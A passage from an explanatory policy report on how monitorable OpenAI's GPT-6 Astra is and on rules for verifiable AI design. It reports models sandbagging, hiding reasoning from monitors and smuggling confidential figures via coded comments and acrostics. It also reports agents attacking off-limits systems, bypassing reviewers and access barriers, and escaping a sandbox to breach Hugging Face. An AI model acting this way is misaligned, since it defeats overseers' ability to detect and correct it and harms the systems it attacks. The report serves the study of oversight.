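Four hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). His colleague Joshua Achiam would neither confirm nor deny the story, according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a critical essay that collects many of the public reactions.

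| Claim | Who makes it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, from its own tests | Confirmed, with measurements |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development | Pachocki called the reporting confused and gave a limit on depth |
| The architecture made Astra harder to monitor | The Information's source and outside critics | Disputed in September, but one of several causes in a November study |
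| OpenAI deliberately limited what people can see of the model's workings to improve its capabilities | Later press reports | Not confirmed when TNW wrote on 5 September |

Pachocki's limit leaves room for a substantial change. If GPT-4 performs 80 layer-steps per token (OpenAI has not published the figure), Astra could perform up to 160. On the 500-step task described earlier, Astra would then have to write down intermediate results at least three times, compared with six for a model as deep as GPT-4. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, but a comparison with its predecessor, Sol, would be more useful. If his limit covers Sol too, Sol could have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra twice GPT-4's depth, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. An auditor with access to Astra's and Sol's architectures could settle this quickly by calculating the opaque serial depth of each.

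### How much Astra can do without writing it down

The main measurements come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with the model. It includes results from UK AISI, which tested Astra before release.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Altered its reasoning text as instructed (texts of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Same ability in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
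| Length of mathematics problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after the model was under instructions to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The first row uses the same test of control over reasoning as the study by OpenAI and several universities. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, succeeded only 1.7% of the time. When testers told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the correct answer.

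In Astra, this ability also grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models. In March, the same study had found that reinforcement learning cut the ability by more than a factor of ten, and The Decoder reported a rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That rate was for longer texts, which are harder to control, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%.

UK AISI cautioned that its mathematics result may be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

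In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning gave a monitor less evidence than Sol's at most lengths, even when nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. This was mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote at length. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though the reason was not always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

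In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI merely told Astra that such a monitor existed, the model wrote much less, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to catch because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a real mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra. This also casts doubt on other safety tests, since a model could hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose.

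Astra did worse at hiding long computations. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult math problems, each requiring at least 1,000 tokens, while it worked on software. A monitor that could see all of Astra's reasoning and actions detected this every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can probably evade monitoring mainly on tasks it can do without writing. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that a harmful task may require written reasoning that contains nothing incriminating, just as a plotter can write train times in a notebook without writing down the plot.

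### Whether better behaviour makes up for it

Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests for misconduct:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an access warning or similar barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system while working on very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
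| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The office figures are for models without the confirmation policy that users get by default. With that policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so the improvement in normal use may be smaller.

A model that misbehaves less can be safer even if it is harder to monitor, depending on how often it misbehaves and how often its monitor misses the misbehavior. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tasks and its monitor misses 10% of those cases, so an average of one goes undetected. If a newer model misbehaves in only 5 of 1,000 tasks but its monitor misses 30% of those cases, an average of 1.5 go undetected. The newer model would leave fewer cases undetected only if its monitor missed less than 20% of them.

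OpenAI identified misconduct in the coding tasks by reading the models' reasoning, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less reasoning. The other rows depend mainly on what the models did, but a model might behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it was being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that the low rate of misconduct was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

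UK AISI's result was less favourable. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of simulated hacking exercises whose rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when the rules more explicitly prohibited it.

### Separating capability from design

In September, OpenAI said Astra had more control over its reasoning mainly because it had become generally more capable without writing its reasoning out. The two abilities had increased together across several generations of models. The company was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it, and quite confident that the architecture was not specifically responsible.

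A model's architecture normally stays the same throughout reinforcement learning, so it can't by itself explain why control over the reasoning grew during that stage. The architecture could still affect how much a model learns from the same training. Accidental grading of a model's reasoning is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI has disclosed that it did this with several earlier models, although its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability.

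*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that general progress can't explain the whole change. Extrapolating from earlier models, it estimates that Astra's greater capability should have raised the time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning to between 5 and 9 minutes, or 1.4 to 2.5 times Sol's 3.6 minutes. Something else would have had to increase it a further 3.4 to 6.2 times to reach 30.9 minutes. These estimates depend on one writer's reading of a trend and on a result that may be inflated. Looping also may not explain the remainder, because OpenAI could have changed its training data or methods at the same time. The essay suggests, for example, that the training data may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

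OpenAI's November study gave a broader explanation than the system card. It compared models from GPT-5 to Astra and, according to Inc. Russia, linked the decline in the transparency of their reasoning to architecture, training methods, efforts to save computation and greater capability. This is compatible with the September statement, which denied only that architecture was responsible for the increase in *control*. A deeper model could write less without being better at following instructions about what to write.

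The study relied on *proxies*, measurable abilities that might indicate whether a model could escape monitoring. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so the researchers treated control as only an indirect sign of risk. For example, being able to write in alternating capitals doesn't mean a model can conceal a plan, or that it would try.

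Test results may also not carry over to ordinary use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) cites a November OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI analysed.

UK AISI's trends paper of 2 December covers frontier models more generally. In tests before release, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that monitorability depends on and found some weakening faster than they had expected. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had already predicted in *Loss of Oversight* that oversight was likely to become harder, partly on the basis of 25 expert interviews. Because that prediction came months before the report about Astra's architecture, it supports the view that more general trends contributed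 to the decline. Other causes may also have contributed, since some of the properties weakened faster than expected.

Greater capability and training therefore probably explain a large part of the decline, and architecture probably explains some of it, but these results don't show exactly how much each contributed. Separating architecture from capability is also partly artificial, because looping is meant to make a model more capable per token. To measure the separate effect of looping, a developer would have to train two models on the same data, with and without looping, and compare their monitorability at equal scores on ordinary tests. Outsiders can do this with small models but not with Astra.

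### What OpenAI uses besides written reasoning

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring in the meantime. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. *Activation probes* look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal numbers. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool calls, and investigating agents can examine the whole transcript and decide whether to alert a person. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

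OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. It raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but earlier models carried out that attack and left a lot of revealing reasoning. The September incident, in which a model reached the internet during training, is a better test because it happened live. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

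More text does not always help a monitor. In a simulation by UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, it missed 19% of violations when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, but the reasoning may have made the violations seem justified. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

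### What critics and competitors say

The critics are more worried about Astra's successors than about Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the reported change might be the worst development for AI safety so far, because a developer that starts with a little looping can easily add more. He helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the story "very bad if true". He then called Pachocki's clarification great news, but urged companies to go no further.

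OpenAI's staff disagree about how much to rely on written reasoning. Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to be a foundation for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break a useful method before anyone had a replacement. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, acknowledged that companies can rely on written reasoning less and less, and called for industry-wide safety requirements.

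Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have said officially whether its models use recurrent depth. Researchers from both companies co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, but they can't make commitments for their employers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he feared a gradual move towards many loops.

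There is some indirect evidence about competitors. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. However, earlier Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* suggests this may be because Anthropic accidentally trained on the reasoning text.

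### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni were the first two authors of the 2025 position paper. Understanding AI gives both sides' accounts.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the research organisation the company had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive message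 by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

Korbak and Balesni connect the dismissals to their work on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak said he had been raising concerns about it for months, and Balesni said all three had been pushing for commitments across the industry. They also deny tipping off The Information.

OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The company called this a significant breach of trust and said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

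The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The three reasons differ, but all could fall under "mishandling sensitive information". Korbak had also publicly supported OpenAI's explanation in September, saying that greater intelligence, not architecture, had caused the decline. But the company would have an incentive to deny retaliation if it had occurred, so other employees can't tell how safe it is to raise similar concerns. This matters for verification because outsiders depend on such employees to learn about design choices that don't appear in a finished product.

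### How much performance pressure explains

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might forgo a change that slightly improves a model but makes its reasoning much less legible. Astra doesn't clearly fit that description. If OpenAI is right, the technique improved efficiency and reduced monitorability only slightly, so a company could adopt it and still claim to have followed the recommendation. Critics of the technique could accept the same recommendation and conclude that adopting it goes against that advice.

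The release of Astra shows that a company may deploy a less monitorable model even when its own researchers helped argue for monitorability. OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability, published it and released the model anyway, citing Astra's better behaviour. It promised not to accept further losses beyond "a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but did not specify the limit in the system card. If Pachocki's figure is correct, the company also held back from using much more looping.

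None of this establishes that competition drove the decision. Outsiders don't know how well an Astra without looping would have performed, what it would have cost to run, or whether it would have been easier to monitor. If OpenAI compared the two designs before choosing one, its records would show how much performance it would have given up by leaving out looping.

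## Ways to encourage verifiable design without requiring it

OpenAI released Astra although it belongs to an industry association that recommends designs with readable reasoning. Governments can discourage such choices while leaving the design to the developer. They can publish advice, hold companies to their public promises, pay for research, set conditions when they buy AI, require developers to disclose what they have built, or give certified developers an advantage in court. These measures differ mainly in what a developer loses by ignoring them.

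### Published best practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an association that OpenAI co-founded, makes four recommendations in its January 2026 brief. Besides its advice on architectures and on not training reasoning to "look nice", it recommends that developers publish tests of monitorability and report the results with each model. It also recommends that they use those results when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. Two of the four recommendations apply only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of them.

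Such advice can ease the coordination problem that IAPS describes, because each company can see what the others have endorsed. But nobody checks whether members comply. OpenAI clearly followed the recommendation to publish test results, since anyone can read them in Astra's system card. Outsiders can't tell whether it followed the recommendation on architecture, because OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. That recommendation also applies only when all else is equal, and almost any useful technique changes something else that matters.

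Government bodies also publish advice. On 12 October 2026 UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the practices the institute considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry. The institute is not a regulator, so its influence depends on companies valuing its expertise and giving it access to their models. Another government can interrupt that access. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. UK AISI has since resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

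Four days later, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur when companies train or test AI agents. The publication's title uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told the government to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

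Several of the practices concern design. As the lawyer Frances Green summarises them in the National Law Review, developers should:

- send agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations;
- keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning;
- make sure agents cannot reach the monitors or the logs;
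- after an incident, preserve the model's weights, checkpoints and rejected tool calls;
- check key facts with people and with models from a different family.

The agencies also define a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security controls. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies count the action as instructed. So the model that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to would probably not have caused a control incident, although its owner would have lost the money.

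A developer can legally ignore these practices, but doing so may be expensive after an accident. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and the injured party can point to a government list of what careful developers do. Green expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. The threat of litigation also gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, because an opponent in court can demand the logs. Green advises companies to reconcile the practices with their rules on data retention and legal privilege before an incident.

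### The White House accord

A public promise goes further than advice because the company itself has said what it will do. Earlier promises had a mixed record. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety policies under commitments made in Seoul in 2024, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company made four promises:

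1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

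None of the accord's four promises covers architecture or readable reasoning, so a company could switch to latent reasoning and still keep them all if it persuaded its auditor that the new controls worked. The switch would make the auditor's job harder, but the accord does not specify how thorough an audit must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings.

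The accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how it might be enforced. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include a company that publicly promises an outside audit and never commissions one.

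This route works best for promises that somebody can check. The FTC could easily establish that a company had no outside auditor or board committee. It would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's word, because nobody has defined that term. The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also warns that the accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. A company might then comply because it fears sanctions that no law describes. This could be effective, but it gives officials a lot of discretion.

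The accord also does not bind companies that haven't signed it. A new developer could ignore the promises unless courts came to treat them as normal industry practice, which the Cato Institute expects would take time. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the accord's four steps into law, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

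### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders can already compare one company's promise with what it later announced. On 12 September, after Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

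| Assessor | Task | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
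| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal numbers during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The assessors will see material that outsiders normally don't, including unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. Apollo's task, which bears directly on verifiable design, is to examine the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI says it will provide records of interventions in training for this work, which might show whether anyone had rewarded the model for reasoning that looked acceptable.

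This is a much larger effort than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives these details. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

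Even so, the assessors have less access than an employee studying the same questions, who could talk to any colleague and read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

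The rules on publication are more balanced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

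Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in his newsletter thezvi, welcomes the assessments but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also see the terms as a retreat.

OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord in its announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes this as a sign of political pressure. In the same week, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control. The accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can fall short of Altman's more demanding promise and still plausibly say it is keeping the accord. Altman never defined "employee-like access". A company that wanted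 outsiders to hold it to such a pledge would have to list the systems, records and staff the pledge covers.

### Research funding and government purchasing

A government can also fund research to reduce the extra computation that verifiable designs can require. In the earlier example of a monitorability tax, a small model that reasoned at length needed 150% more computation than a large one that did the same work. If research cut that to 20%, some developers would accept it without further pressure. Research could also produce better ways to read a model's internal numbers, which would make its written reasoning less important.

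UK AISI runs one such programme, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested in October that the country could also use its experience in semiconductor design to build expertise in AI verification. Some checks that auditors would like to make depend on chips that can report their own configuration, so building that expertise could eventually remove an obstacle that AI developers can't remove alone.

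Developers can ignore the results of funded research. Funding works best when researchers make a verifiable design that is as good or nearly as good as the alternative. Secrecy can also limit the research, because academics can't test how well their results apply to an architecture that a company won't describe.

Purchasing conditions give a developer a more direct reason to change its product. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments that buy proprietary systems to keep the right to access the systems, test them and authorize outside audits. The directive doesn't stop suppliers from selling opaque systems to other buyers.

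A department can favor verifiable systems in a tender without excluding opaque ones. For example, it could award 15 of the 100 points for how easily an auditor can check the product. Suppose an opaque system scores 3 of those 15 points and 80 of the other 85, while a readable one scores 12 and 74. The readable system wins by 86 points to 83, although it scores slightly lower on the other criteria. Suppliers can still offer opaque systems, but they lose points for doing so.

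How much a government department can influence AI design through its purchasing depends on its share of the market. If the state is the main customer, as it often is for systems that assess benefit claims, suppliers will probably build what it asks for. A company that trains one general model for the whole world is unlikely to change the model's architecture for a customer that brings in 1% of its revenue. It may still agree to provide better logs or allow an audit, because neither requires retraining the model.

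### Compulsory disclosure

Two American states go further and require the largest developers to publish safety information, but let them choose their own designs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with every new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

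The law makes a voluntary policy closer to binding. A company that includes a pledge about readable reasoning in its framework must keep that pledge while it is in force. The company can remove the pledge, as Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its own policy, but it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company might therefore promise less.

The fine is unlikely to influence a developer's choice of architecture, because $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company at the revenue threshold. A developer has more to fear from how customers, journalists and courts use the information it publishes. But it can remove trade secrets from that information, and it will probably treat its architecture as one.

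New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Britain plans to introduce reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses through amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Neither state's law specifies a measure of monitorability. A developer could therefore comply while its model's reasoning became less informative, and outsiders might learn of the change only after an incident.

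### Five indicators of monitorability

IAPS has proposed a way to fill this gap. Davies and Guest presented a first version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, with four indicators plus outside access to models' written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) updates the proposal to take account of Astra. It adds a fifth indicator, which combines the outside access with information about the architecture.

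| Indicator | Question | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Does the model still need to write out complex reasoning? | Raw reasoning text and relevant architecture details, for approved outsiders only |
| Naturalness | Can a person follow the text? | An average readability score from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Does the text match what the model computed? | Results from several kinds of test |
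| Detection | Does the monitor catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| Uplift | How much does reading the reasoning help? | The monitor's results with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

Faithfulness needs more than one test because a model's written reasoning can mislead in different ways. To check whether a model decides on an answer first and invents reasons afterwards, testers can add a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion, and see whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. To check whether a model relies on the content of its reasoning or only on the extra computation that writing allows, they can alter or delete some of the steps, which should lower its performance if the content matters. If a model hides information in its exact choice of words, rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the model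 perform worse.

Uplift can be negative. In the UK AISI simulation described earlier, it was −32 percentage points because the monitor missed more violations when it could also read the reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to include at least one scenario in which the reasoning is biased, which could expose this problem before a company relies on such a monitor.

Davies and Bearman also checked what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October. All three companies fully reported uplift but were rated "partial" on each of the other four indicators, which could mean, for example, that a company had tested only one subject or published only summaries. They conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported every indicator, which is true only if partial reports count. The audit shows that companies can measure all five indicators, but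 none has yet shown that it will report any except uplift in full.

The companies also measure these things differently, so readers can't rank the companies. Davies and Bearman complain about this, but their own proposal lets the developer choose the test, because a company can train a model to do well on a fixed test without making the model easier to monitor. A regulator could perhaps get both benefits by requiring one common test for comparison and letting each company add its own.

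They chose the five from 21 candidates, scoring each on criteria such as how informative it was and whether an outsider could check it. The scores are mostly their own judgment, although they consulted about ten researchers. They favored signs of poor monitorability over its causes, partly because companies treat details of their training as commercially sensitive. As a result, the public might learn that a model's reasoning had become less faithful without learning that the developer had rewarded it for sounding harmless.

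Publishing these figures could embarrass a company into keeping its design checkable. But OpenAI's disclosures about Astra brought critical press coverage and questions from a US senator, and it released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputation alone may not be enough. A voluntary system can also put candid companies at a disadvantage, since a rival that measures nothing has no decline to report. Perhaps the best argument for compulsory disclosure is that it would remove this disadvantage.

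### Disclosure before a model is released

System cards describe finished models, after the developer has already paid for training. Redwood Research therefore wants disclosure to start earlier, when stopping work on an architecture is cheaper. Its September 2026 proposal covers all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier, including prototypes that developers use only for research.

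Companies would first report the opaque serial depth of these models. To protect trade secrets, they could give it as a multiple of an open model's depth. The looped model from the earlier calculation would be reported as "four times" the standard one, without revealing how many layers it had. Outsiders would confirm the figure but might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough if staff also had a way to report false statements to the assessors. OpenAI's rules for Apollo would make this difficult because OpenAI chooses whom the assessors may interview.

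A company could also report how well its models perform without written reasoning, compared with their overall ability. If a new training method improved performance without written reasoning much faster than past trends suggest, the models might be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Such reports could reveal changes that leave the architecture and its depth untouched.

The second part of the proposal is a regular review, perhaps every six months. Companies would publish their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, and outside experts would see the unedited results, run their own experiments and report publicly. Finally, each company would publish a policy saying which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one was acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much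 it invests in such architectures, for example as a share of its research computing power.

If OpenAI had published such a policy before it trained Astra, critics could have compared the model with a stated limit. However, OpenAI could still have set a generous limit, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this kind of reporting would reveal some intellectual property.

Developers already show some willingness to share these details privately. Davies and Bearman cite Google DeepMind's statement that it may give assessors raw reasoning text when an assessment calls for it. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it also warns of accidental leaks. Each company decides for itself when these conditions are met. A disclosure law could give that decision to a regulator without requiring either company to use a particular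 design.

### Legal advantages for certified developers

A state can also reward developers that pass an outside check. In the best-known proposals, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called *independent verification organisations*, to certify developers that meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom has drafted model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

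Connecticut has gone furthest, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In spring 2026, the state enacted a law creating a multi-year pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate from one of them will help a company defend itself in court but will not protect it completely.

California's SB 813 would let developers earn protection from some liability claims by meeting the standards of a body accredited by the state's attorney general. LawAI writes that the bill failed in the 2026 session, but Gizmodo reported in September that the governor had signed it. Anyone using the bill as a precedent would need to check the California legislature's record first.

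The value of a certificate depends on what the developer would otherwise expect to pay. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of facing a $500 million lawsuit. It would lose half of such cases without a certificate and 30% with one. (All these figures are invented.) The certificate then saves it an average of

0.02 × (0.5 − 0.3) × $500 million = $2 million a year

This would pay for a limited audit and perhaps a moderate one, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. It would also give the company a reason to keep good logs or use a readable model if that made the audit cheaper. But the company would not accept a design that added $10 million a year to its computing costs just to get the certificate.

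The calculation also assumes that injured people can prove their case. If a system is so opaque that nobody can show what went wrong, its developer may win in court without a certificate. The developers whose systems are hardest to check may therefore be the least interested in certification. A state could reduce this problem by requiring logs, or by making uncertified developers prove that they took reasonable care.

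### Certifiers chosen and paid by developers

LawAI's main objection is that developers would normally choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. Suppose a certifier earns $1 million a year from a large developer that will switch to a competitor if it is refused certification. If the certifier passes the developer without good reason, there is a 1% chance that the state will find out and withdraw the certifier's licence, which is worth $20 million in future profits. The expected loss from leniency is $200,000, less than the $1 million the certifier would lose by being strict. Strictness becomes the better financial choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds 5%.

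Finance had the same weakness before the 2008 crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many with top ratings later failed.

Supporters can reply that the state controls the licences and that certifiers have reputations to protect. But much of the reason for using private verifiers is that they understand the technology better than the state does, so the state may struggle to recognise a lenient certificate. The state could instead assign a certifier to each developer and pay the certifier from a common fund. It could also require every certifier to publish how often it refuses a certificate, although a low refusal rate might only mean that its clients were careful.

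The White House accord has the same feature, since its signatories pick their own auditors. The Cato Institute considers this an advantage because it avoids problems of government licensing, such as rules too rigid for a new technology. But letting developers pick their auditors also makes an audit's independence depend largely on the developer's goodwill. Apollo's right to tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm a finding is a partial safeguard, and a legislature could make such a right a condition of any certificate.

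LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims from its own capital, so it has a reason to inspect its customers carefully and to charge less for systems whose risks it can measure. Lower premiums would reward verifiable design without anyone prescribing it. This should work reasonably well for frequent, moderate losses, such as damage by warehouse robots, but insurers have little data for pricing rare catastrophes. And because an insurer can't lose more than the capital it holds, its premiums would not reflect the full harm of a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

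## Ways to require verifiable design

Certificates, insurance discounts and government contracts reward verifiable design, but a developer can forgo them and build an opaque system, which a binding rule would prohibit. A legislature writing such a rule must first decide whether to prescribe the design, the result or the developer's way of working. That choice depends largely on what the regulator knows.

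### What the regulator has to know

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed this choice in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which draws on rules about food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals. They classify rules by the stage at which the government intervenes in a company's work. Technology-based rules govern what the company does, performance-based rules govern the results, and management-based rules govern the planning. These correspond to design, outcome and process rules.

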